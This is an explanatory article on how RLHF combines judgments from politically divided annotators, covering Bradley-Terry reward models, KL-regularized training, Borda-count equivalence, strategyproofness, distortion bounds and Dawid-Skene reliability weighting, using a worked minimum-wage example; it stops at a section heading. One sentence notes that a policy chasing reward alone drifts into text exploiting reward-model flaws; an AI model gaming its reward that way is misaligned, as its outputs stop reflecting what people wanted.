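# Combining the Judgments of Politically Divided Annotators When Training AI Models

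## How divided judgments enter a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training an AI language model to give the answers people want. Before RLHF, the model has only learned to predict text, and it tends to reproduce whatever was in its training text, including abuse and falsehoods. Developers therefore pay people, called annotators, to judge the model's answers, then train it further on those judgments.

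Annotators largely agree on many requests, but they often split into camps on abortion or immigration, and the developer still has to train one model. Any procedure that turns several people's judgments into one label, score or ranking is an aggregation rule, and the choice of rule can determine the result. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same rankings.

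### From comparisons to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Annotators first rank a model's answers. Where several people ranked the same answers, the developer then aggregates their rankings. The developer uses the result to train a reward model, which can score any answer, and finally uses the reward model to train the language model. Outlines of RLHF can easily omit aggregation as a separate step, as the three-stage outline in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) does.

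Annotators usually compare two answers, because most people find it easier to pick the better of two than to write a good one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and the user should check. The annotator preferred the second answer. The developer stores the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and collects many thousands of such records.

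The reward model is often itself a language model whose final layer the developer has swapped for one that puts out a single number. To connect those numbers with the annotators' choices, developers generally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each comparison is log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred))), which is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points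 and 2.13 when it trails by two.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers. Left to chase the score alone, the policy would drift into odd text that exploits flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model, and the policy π maximizes

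expected score − (1/β) × KL(π, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions lie, and β sets how hard the training pushes. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score).

That exponential can magnify a majority preference when annotators are divided. Suppose 75 of 100 annotators prefer A to B. If the reward model is fitted to this pair alone, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is log 3, about 1.1 points. With β at 1, training triples the odds of the policy giving A rather than B. With β at 5, it multiplies them by 243. The policy can therefore come to give A almost every time, even though a quarter of the annotators did not prefer it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that seemingly minor aggregation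 errors in the reward model can grow large in the policy.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. An answer's score then measures how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the starting model was. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula and does not determine whose preferences count, so it "inherits the same aggregation problem", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it.

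### One true score

The formula has a term for an answer's score, r(A), but none for the person judging it. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this assumes a true reward function exists and that people's stated preferences reflect it, with some noise. Under that assumption, each of the 100 annotators had the same 75% chance of choosing A, and most of the 25 who chose B would choose A on another day. But the same split could also come from 75 people who would always choose A and 25 who would always choose B, and the fitted gap between the two scores would still be 1.1 points.

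For some work the assumption does little harm. If one answer names the right president and the other names a predecessor, annotators who disagree can't both be right. Coyne's paper also suggests a defense that doesn't depend on facts. Annotators may be there to apply the developer's own judgment to cases its staff have no time for. OpenAI's researchers described their work on InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in these terms: "we are aligning to our preferences". They screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Given that aim, an annotator who departs from the company's view has made a mistake, even if the opinion has merit.

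Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants let crowdworkers interpret the two terms for themselves, which Coyne reads as treating the workers as independent evidence. Coyne's third possibility is that annotators have a kind of authority as a representative sample of the public. The assumption of one true score is weakest here, because a representative who votes with the minority has not made an error. Fitting a reward model to such votes still produces a single ranking, and Halpern and colleagues argue that this goes beyond statistical estimation and is a collective decision.

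### Slips, tastes and conflicts of value

Annotators disagree for several reasons, and the reasons call for different treatment.

Some disagreement comes from slips, as when annotators get tired, click the wrong box or misread unclear instructions. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes these slips as noise, which developers can generally reduce by correcting mistakes and improving the task. Similarly, annotators with no opinion may give a rating because the form requires one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked in PRISM for people who had rated the identical exchange more than once. One annotator scored a greeting, "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored an answer that only repeated the question at 47 and then at 1. Among 44 such cases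 with a shift of at least 15 points, the researchers judged that 25 involved no real preference. The sample is small and contains only ratings that had already proved unstable, so it provides little evidence of how common slips are.

Other disagreement is a matter of taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined comparisons that divided the annotators of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and assigned each comparison one or more causes. Answer length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. In one case, annotators had to choose between replies of 356 and 53 words to a user who asked whether gold or silver makes the better gift necklace. Errors in the answers, which some annotators may miss or forgive, contributed to 14% and 24% of cases respectively. Most of these disagreements were therefore neither annotator mistakes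 nor political.

Annotators' values also conflict in the same data, mostly over what an assistant should refuse to do. For example, one user asked for ideas for a video game in which the player overthrows the US government. Annotators split over the responses from two models, one of which declined while the other helped enthusiastically. Safety was a factor in 16% of the divided MultiPref cases and none of the divided HelpSteer2 cases. Both datasets consist largely of everyday requests, so these percentages are a poor guide to how annotators would divide over questions about gun control.

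Differing ratings on a political topic do not always reflect a conflict of values. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and later at 54. They attribute the difference to what the annotator had in mind at the time, since the reply can look either balanced or evasive.

The totals alone do not show which kind of disagreement produced them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for comparisons collected without names. Suppose the judgments on a pair of answers divide 50–50. Every annotator may have chosen at random, half may always choose A and half always B, or nobody may have had a preference but everyone had to pick because the form required it. All three populations produce the same data, and any test for telling two of them apart will be wrong at least half the time for one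 of the two. The difference matters because a developer might average away random choices but would have reason to preserve a lasting split. Telling error from dissent requires more information, such as a second judgment from the same person.

### Polarization

Polarization here means disagreement in which the same people fall on opposite sides across many questions, so a conflict of values on one question is not by itself polarization. Suppose 100 people answer two yes-or-no questions, and each question divides them 50–50. If the answers are unrelated, about 25 people hold each of the four possible combinations, and two people who disagree on one question are as likely as not to agree on the other. If instead 50 people answer yes to both questions and 50 answer no to both, there are two camps, even though each question still divides people 50–50.

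The definition follows *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008), which argues that the alignment of opinions across issues threatens social integration more than extreme opinions on any single issue do. *Public Ideological Polarization* (Pattison, 2025) quantifies a similar idea by multiplying the total spread of opinion by the share of it that lies along a single dimension. With yes coded as 1 and no as −1, the total spread in the example is 2 in both populations. The share along one dimension is a half when the answers are unrelated and 1 when there are two camps, so the measure is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.

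Studies differ on how much more polarized the American public has become in this sense. Baldassarri and Gelman found that between 1972 and 2004 people's opinions came to match their party much more closely but became only slightly more correlated with one another. Pattison finds a rise over three decades, but attributes most of it to greater disagreement in general, with race-related issues as the notable exception. Researchers quoted in The Debrief's *U.S. Political Polarization Didn't Rise Gradually* give more weight to bundling. They say that in 1988 people with generally right-leaning opinions did not necessarily hold more restrictive views on abortion than people on the left, but now they tend to. A developer therefore cannot assume that a pool of annotators divides neatly into two camps.

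Hiring more annotators makes random slips cancel out, but where the camps do exist, it leaves them split in whatever ratio the developer happened to recruit. When disagreement is polarized, a person's judgments on some questions also help predict their judgments on others.

### Splits that the data do not show

To notice a split, a developer needs at least two people's judgments of the same pair of answers, and to recognize it as polarization, the developer must also know which judgments came from the same person. Public datasets often lack one or the other. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried to compare different pools of annotators in four datasets but had to drop two. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same answer. HelpSteer2's release contains averaged scores and no record of who gave them. Four datasets is a small sample, though all four are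 prominent.

Zhang and colleagues later released the individual HelpSteer2 judgments with the help of the dataset's creators. They note that the original release had also left out the examples on which annotators disagreed most. A reward model trained on such a release gets no data on the strongest disagreements and only the combined judgment on the remaining examples.

In their experiments, reward models trained on majority labels favored one answer about as firmly when annotators had split as when they had agreed. Training on every individual judgment did not fix this.

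### A running example

The following invented example allows aggregation rules to be compared on the same data. A developer asks 100 annotators to rate three answers to a policy question, such as whether the government should raise the minimum wage. "For" argues for the increase, "Against" argues against it, and "Balanced" presents the case for each side. Group 1 has 60 annotators and group 2 has 40, and the two groups disagree on this and most other political questions. Each figure below is an approval score, which is a group's average rating of an answer from 0 to 1.

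| Answer | Group 1 (60 annotators) | Group 2 (40 annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| For | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Against | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The two groups have opposite preferences and differ in size. Both find "Balanced" acceptable, but each prefers its own side's answer. The numbers are tidier than real data would be, and the developer in the example knows which group each annotator belongs to, which is seldom true in practice. The example also doesn't settle whether either side is right about the minimum wage.

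Three kinds of rule could turn this table into a training signal. Averaging gives every judgment equal weight, whether by mean rating, majority vote or pooled comparisons. An annotator-reliability model estimates how accurate each annotator is and weights their judgments accordingly. A bridging algorithm scores an answer by its approval among people who usually disagree with one another.

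## Averaging the annotators' judgments

The simplest way to turn that table into a training signal is to average the judgments, counting every annotator equally regardless of group. The developer then doesn't have to decide whose opinion is worth more. Averaging also works on the many datasets that don't identify their annotators, and it is easy to explain and check.

Economists also have a formal argument for averaging. In 1955 John Harsanyi showed that if a society's ranking of outcomes obeys the usual axioms for choice under risk, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, the numbers for how much each person values each outcome. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use this result to justify judging a model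 by such a sum. But the theorem doesn't settle what the weights should be, and it concerns how much people value outcomes, while most annotators report only which of two answers they prefer.

Averaging also cancels out random errors, but errors that lean one way remain. Ghafouri and colleagues found such a bias in two RLHF datasets. When they dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgment on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points out of 100.

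### Ratings, votes and comparisons

The developer in the running example could take each answer's mean rating. "For" gets 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.58, "Balanced" gets 0.65 and "Against" gets 0.42, so "Balanced" wins.

If annotators always choose the answer their group rates higher, a majority vote picks "For". All 60 members of group 1 rank it first, and it beats each rival 60 to 40 in head-to-head votes. The result doesn't reflect how close group 1 comes to accepting "Balanced" or how much group 2 dislikes "For".

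The standard method in RLHF is to pool all the comparisons and fit Bradley-Terry scores to them. In the example every pair splits 60–40, and a 60–40 split on its own corresponds to a gap of log 1.5, or about 0.41, between the two scores. Three answers can't all be 0.41 apart. If "For" is 0.41 above "Balanced" and "Balanced" is 0.41 above "Against", then "For" is 0.81 above "Against", which predicts that it wins 69% of the time instead of 60%. The best fit is a compromise that again puts "For" first, with scores of about +0.27 for "For", 0 for "Balanced" and −0.27 for "Against".

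A single set of scores fits some data much worse than this. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes, any ranking contradicts at least one of the three majorities. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a reward model that can tell more answers apart can make this problem worse, because it has to fit more comparisons, including more that no single set of scores can satisfy. In their tests on preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

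### How training enlarges a narrow lead

Training can turn a modest lead in score, such as 0.27 against 0, into a large lead in probability. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give any of the three answers, and training makes each answer's probability proportional to exp(score/0.1), which is a β of 10 in the earlier formula. The three exponentials are about 15, 1 and 0.07, so "For" has a probability of about 93%.

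| Answer | Mean rating | Average share of comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score | Share of the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.58 | 60% | +0.27 | 93% |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 50% | 0 | 6% |
| Against | 0.42 | 40% | −0.27 | 0.4% |

If the developer put the mean ratings into the same formula, "Balanced" would get 63% of the answers and "For" 31%, so the most common answer would be different from the one produced with Bradley-Terry scores. Ratings and Bradley-Terry scores are in different units, so these percentages don't show which method favors its top answer more strongly.

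With only two answers, as in the earlier 75–25 example, training raises the annotators' odds to the power β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, say typical settings are equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. At a β of 10, an 80–20 split among annotators produces a policy that gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. Without any penalty for moving away from the starting model, even a 51–49 split produces a policy that gives only the majority's answer, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out.

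This sharpening can help by removing random error, much as a majority vote would. In the dataset from Anthropic's 2022 work, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this disagreement is probably random error. But sharpening also removes harmless variety. When the researchers asked a model trained with DPO for short stories about a doctor and a relative, it often gave the doctor the same name.

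The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model and keeps its answers varied. Slocum and colleagues' remedy is to separate these two effects, so that a developer can increase variety without changing anything else. At one setting, the policy reproduces the annotators' split, so if they divide 60–40 between two answers, the policy's answers do too. The researchers got the best results somewhere between that setting and standard training, because quality fell when the answers became too varied.

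Matching the split has an odd result on a political question, because a user who asks once gets one of the views at random. If the policy used exp(score) with no further sharpening, it would answer "For" 43% of the time, "Balanced" 33% and "Against" 25%, so all the views would appear among the model's answers but a single user might see only one.

### Pooled comparisons follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a developer who pools comparisons from people who disagree is using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by its average rate of winning against the others. Their theorem states that Bradley-Terry training gives answer A a higher score than answer B exactly when A has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can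 give any answer any score.

The scores fit best when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the data, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. In the example, the fitted scores predict that "For" beats "Balanced" 57% of the time and "Against" 63% of the time, which averages to the observed 60%. An answer with a higher score also has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so ranking the answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

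The Borda count and majority rule can produce different winners. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the example of five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colors three to two. But red beats green five to zero, which gives red seven pairwise wins to blue's six. The reward model therefore scores red highest, although it would score blue highest if green were not an option.

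The result therefore depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose the running example had a fourth answer, a muddled attempt at balance that both groups rate at 0.40. "For" beats it 60 to 40, as it does every other answer, so its average win rate stays at 60%. "Balanced" beats it 100 to 0, which raises the average win rate of "Balanced" to 67% and puts it ahead of "For", even though nobody has changed their mind about either answer. Developers usually sample the answers from a model, so the winner on a contested question can depend on how many weak versions of each position the model wrote.

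If the theorem's conditions fail, the result can be further from what annotators want. According to *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Bradley-Terry fitting can contradict pairwise majorities even when every pair gets the same number of comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* restates the stronger result that, when a reward model's score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the fit can reverse a preference that every annotator shares. The proof uses two almost identical answers, so the reversal does little harm in that case. In recent theoretical work, however, Dong and colleagues report that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each pair, and that a reweighted version of the Bradley-Terry fit can prevent both failures.

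Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data. Anthropic had asked annotators to compare some answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the researchers trained one reward model on each set of comparisons and a third on both. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The harmlessness model scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, the helpfulness model for 52.4%, and the pooled model for 25.1%. The pooled data did not record which standard each comparison used. The researchers propose keeping a distribution of scores for each answer rather than a single score.

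### Strength of preference

Comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose group 1 rated "Balanced" at 0.20 instead of 0.65. Its members would still prefer "For" to "Balanced" and "Balanced" to "Against", so every comparison would stay the same. But the mean rating of "Balanced" would fall to 0.38, and "For" would have the highest mean. A developer who has only the comparisons can't distinguish this case from the original one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone.

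They also give a condition under which pooled comparisons do rank answers by average utility. Roughly, people's opinions must vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently between answers. This could hold where annotators differ mostly because of accidental mistakes. It fails in a polarized population, because opinions of "For" and "Against" vary widely while opinions of "Balanced" do not, and people who like "For" predictably dislike "Against".

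One of their examples is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 users each lose one unit of utility in time wasted on this information, while the other 20 each gain ten. Including it would produce a total gain of 200 units and a total loss of 80. But 80% of comparisons go against including it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

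Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) show in *The Sign Estimator* that this discount can be extreme. In their example, 70% of people slightly prefer one option and the other 30% strongly prefer its rival. If the mild preference is worth 1 unit of utility and the strong one 10, the majority's option has an average utility 2.3 lower than its rival's. It still wins 51% of comparisons, because people with the mild preference choose it only 73% of the time, while those with the strong preference already choose the rival almost every time. Making the strong preference stronger would therefore change almost nothing.

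Aouad and colleagues' proposed fix changes the training formula so that the reward model learns only which option the majority prefers in each comparison, not how large the majority is. In a simulation with artificial personas modeled on real people, this cut disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The proof behind the fix requires opinions to be symmetric around their average, which is not the case when there are two camps of unequal size. In the running example, their method would still choose "For", since a majority prefers it to each of its two rivals.

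Comparisons ignore how strongly annotators hold their preferences, which has the advantage of limiting how far a few people with extreme preferences can move the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### The incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences. In the running example, group 2 honestly ranks "Against" first, "Balanced" second and "For" last. "For" wins, and group 2 rates it at only 0.10. If group 2's members instead claim to prefer "Balanced" to "Against", "Balanced" beats "Against" 100 to 0, and its average win rate rises to 70%, above the 60% of "For". "Balanced" then wins, and group 2 rates it at 0.65.

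Group 1 could respond by claiming to prefer "Against" to "Balanced". If group 2 is lying as well, "For" wins again. But if group 2 has gone back to telling the truth, all 100 annotators say they prefer "Against" to "Balanced", and "Against", the answer group 1 likes least, wins with an average of 70%.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for learning from diverse annotators are not strategyproof. In the paper's worst case for one of these methods, a single annotator ruins the result for everyone by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that matters to no one.

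However, with k annotators, any strategyproof rule achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof relies on a classic theorem in voting theory, by which a strategyproof rule must always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a rule that is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions. It estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median, so annotators gain little by exaggerating. The developer must therefore know which comparisons came from the same person.

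Wojtowicz and colleagues identify a case in which pooling is safe. In their model, every decision is between two options, and the deployed system chooses each option at the rate the fitted scores predict. If annotators choose consistently, and each has the same share of the labels on every question, the system in effect follows a randomly drawn annotator, so nobody gains by lying. The result doesn't cover a system that training has pushed toward choosing the higher-scoring option more often than the scores predict.

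All of this is theoretical, and it requires annotators who know the aggregation rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule". A paid worker who sees isolated pairs of answers and never learns how those judgments affected the model has little information for choosing ratings strategically. An organized group that rates answers in a public app would find it easier to do so.

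### How much average welfare pooling can lose

Pooling looks fairly harmless on average in the running example. "For" has a mean rating of 0.58 and the best answer has 0.65, so the best answer is only 1.12 times as good. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large this ratio can get and call its worst case the method's distortion. A distortion of 2 means that the best possible policy could give people twice as much average utility as the one the method produced.

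In their model each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and chooses between two answers by a personal version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × (u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are that person's own utilities, and γ sets how reliably people choose the answer they value more. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

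D = (γ/2) × (1 + exp(−γ)) / (1 − exp(−γ))

even with unlimited data. When nothing ties the policy to the starting model, pooled comparisons have a distortion of at most D².

| γ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | D, the best guarantee any rule can give | D², the ceiling for pooled comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

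The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices carry information about the strength of a preference. Someone who picks A over B 55% of the time probably cares little, but someone who always picks A might care a little or a lot. The 60–40 splits in the running example assume that annotators always choose the answer their group rates higher. If they instead follow this formula with γ at 10, their choices vary a little and "For" still ranks first. With γ at 5, members of group 1 choose "Balanced" over "For" 22% of the time, while members of group 2 choose "For" over "Balanced" only 6% of the time, and "Balanced" has the highest Borda count.

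The proof that no rule can do better than D uses an example in which a small minority has strong preferences. When γ is 5, just under 5% of people in the example value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.02. Every pair of answers then splits 50–50, so no rule can pick out A from the data, even though A provides about 2.5 times as much average utility as any other answer.

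RLHF's worst-case distortion is much higher when the policy is kept close to the starting model, and it can grow exponentially in γ. In the example Gölz and colleagues construct, most comparisons involve one popular answer that the starting model almost never gives. The policy can't move far enough to give that answer, which leaves two others. Their scores depend mostly on how each did against the popular answer, and the higher-scoring one can be far worse on average. If the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

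An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback achieves D in all these settings. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a head-to-head vote, rather than fitting scores. These results are for worst cases, though, and on the running example's 60–40 votes Nash learning would choose "For" every time, because "For" beats both rivals.

An answer can also have a good average when one group rates it badly. "For" has a mean rating of 0.58, but group 2 rates it at 0.10. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not the groups within it. Their method gives different groups different answers. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, it had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

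### Richer ratings, soft labels and balanced recruitment

A defender of averaging can reply that many of these problems come from the data, not from weighting annotators equally. If comparisons don't record how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another, the developer can ask them. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) collected over 25,000 judgments from five annotators, who stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with another. The annotators reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing between the answers. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less error than a model trained on choices alone.

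Whitfill and Slocum say they model the preferences of one developer, not of a divided public. In a divided public, people can easily exaggerate their strength ratings, and mean ratings favor "Balanced" in the running example only if people rate honestly. If group 1 rated "For" at 1 and the other two answers at 0, the mean for "For" would rise to 0.64 and the mean for "Balanced" would fall to 0.26. If group 2 also rated "Against" at 1 and the others at 0, the means would be 0.60 for "For", 0 for "Balanced" and 0.40 for "Against", the same as each answer's share of first-choice votes.

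Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, found that several major RLHF projects asked annotators to rate how much better one answer was than another on a scale with several points, but then trained on little more than which answer was better. Discarding the finer ratings can hide polarization. In the paper's example, 60% of people approve of an abortion policy and the same share approve of a traffic policy, but on a finer scale opinions on abortion cluster at the two extremes.

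The researchers also tested whether averaging makes good use of graded ratings. They asked 39 crowdworkers in Thailand to answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then used answers from up to 20 of them to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19. One method averaged the answers and adjusted the result toward a typical distribution. The other trained a small neural network to combine them. On a two-point scale, the network needed about 17 people to match what averaging achieved with 18. On a five-point scale, it needed about 10, which is 44% fewer than averaging.

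Averaging estimates the share of people who give a score at or below some level by using only whether each person did so. The network can also use how far below that level a person scored, and can learn that a particular person is usually harsh. Kagrecha and colleagues measured how well each method predicts a population's opinions, which is a different task from choosing an answer that a divided population will accept. Their network also needs a record of which person gave each rating, so it loses the anonymity that makes averaging attractive.

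A smaller change is to use soft labels, which record that "For" won 60% of the votes against "Balanced" rather than only that it won. With majority labels, "For" would appear to win every comparison, and fitting the model would keep raising its score. Soft labels keep the score at +0.27, the same as when the developer pools every individual judgment. But the 93% in the running example came from that score, so soft labels don't prevent sharpening, and they still don't record how strong each preference is.

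Balanced recruitment addresses unequal group sizes. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) shows that a pooled reward model fits a mixture of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the judgments. An annotator who labels twice as many pairs therefore has twice the influence. A developer could balance the groups by recruiting 50 people from each or by collecting more comparisons from group 2.

In the running example, this would remove the advantage of "For" without making "Balanced" win. Every pair would split 50–50, all three scores would be 0, and the policy would stay where it started. Even a slightly uneven pool, with 51 annotators from group 1 and 49 from group 2, would again give "For" about 93% of the answers if β were 100, at the top of the usual range. Mean ratings from an evenly split pool would favor "Balanced", at 0.65 against 0.50 for each of the others.

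Recruiting equal numbers of annotators from each group also gives individual people unequal influence when the groups differ in size. If the public divides 60–40, each member of the smaller group gets one and a half times the influence of a member of the larger one. And to recruit evenly, the developer has to find out which group each annotator belongs to.

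## Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

Averaging gives a careless annotator as much influence as a careful one. An annotator-reliability model corrects for this by weighting annotators by their estimated accuracy. When a question has a right answer, this weighting can recover it even if a majority vote gets it wrong.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) measures the benefit of weighting in a simulation of a factual sorting task. Two of the 12 simulated annotators were adversarial, meaning they were wrong more often than right. With three judgments per item, majority vote recovered 81.2% of the true labels, while the best-known reliability model, Dawid-Skene, recovered 88.2%. Without the two adversaries, Dawid-Skene's lead shrank to 3–3.5 percentage points. The lead grew to 8.7–10.8 points when annotators were more likely to miss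 a true match than to report a false one, because Dawid-Skene estimates the two error rates separately.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were concerned with errors in patient records, where the true answer may be unavailable. The difficulty is circular. To find out who is accurate, one needs the true labels, and to find the true labels, it helps to know who is accurate. The solution is to guess one and use it to improve the other. *DAiSEE* (2016), which applies the method to labels of boredom and engagement in video clips, breaks it into four steps:

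1. Guess the correct label of each item from the annotators' votes, for example by majority.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and work out each annotator's error rate.
3. Recompute the most likely label of each item, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

The third step amounts to a weighted vote, as *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) shows. Suppose there are two possible labels, equally likely at the outset, and an annotator is right with probability p whichever label is true. A vote from this annotator multiplies the odds of the chosen label by p/(1−p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight of

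log(p / (1 − p))

An annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has 0.41. If one 90% annotator disagrees with five 60% annotators, the lone annotator narrowly wins, 2.20 to 2.03. Someone who is right half the time has a weight of zero. Below 50% the weight is negative, so a vote counts against the label the annotator chose. This makes sense for an adversary, whose regular mistakes reveal the right answer.

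Multiplying the odds this way is correct only if annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists this among the model's assumptions, along with each annotator behaving the same way throughout.

Dawid-Skene is still a standard point of comparison. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) tests new methods against it and two later models, GLAD and MACE. GLAD adds a difficulty for each item, so a mistake on a hard item lowers an annotator's estimated reliability less. MACE is designed to detect spammers, and it assumes that each annotator either gives the true label or produces noise. Like Dawid-Skene, both models assume that every item has one true label.

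### Versions for preference data

When annotators compare answers, a developer can build reliability into the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each annotator j a consistency parameter c:

P(annotator j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c_j × (r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point higher than B, an annotator with c = 1 chooses A 73% of the time, as in the ordinary formula. The rate is 95% with c = 3 and 55% with c = 0.2. Fitting the scores and the parameters together gives more influence to annotators whose choices closely follow the shared scores.

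Liu and colleagues point out that a single reliability parameter can't describe an annotator who is reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. Some newer methods therefore let the parameter vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. Others use it to choose which annotator to ask next. If the parameter partly measures agreement with the majority, these methods would also send more of the later work to annotators in the majority.

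*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) weights each annotator's vote on a comparison by reliability, then gives the comparison more influence in DPO training if reliable annotators agree on it and less if it is contested. If 60 annotators had a reliability score of 1 and the 40 who disagreed had a score of 0.5, their split would count as 75–25 instead of 60–40, making the comparison look less contested than it was.

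A third version, *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), needs no repeated guessing. It records each vote as +1 or −1 and calculates how strongly each pair of annotators' votes vary together. It then weights the annotators by their entries in the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix, which is the single pattern that accounts for most of the agreement. Someone who tends to agree with many others gets a large weight. The method again assumes that annotators' errors are independent.

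The researchers tested this on simulated users, with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, who compared the movements of a simulated walking robot. In about 90% of the simulated crowds, the weighted labels had fewer errors than majority labels. The improvement was usually less than four percentage points and was largest where users differed most in accuracy. All of these users were trying to apply the same standard, so any disagreement among them came from error.

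### Screening by agreement

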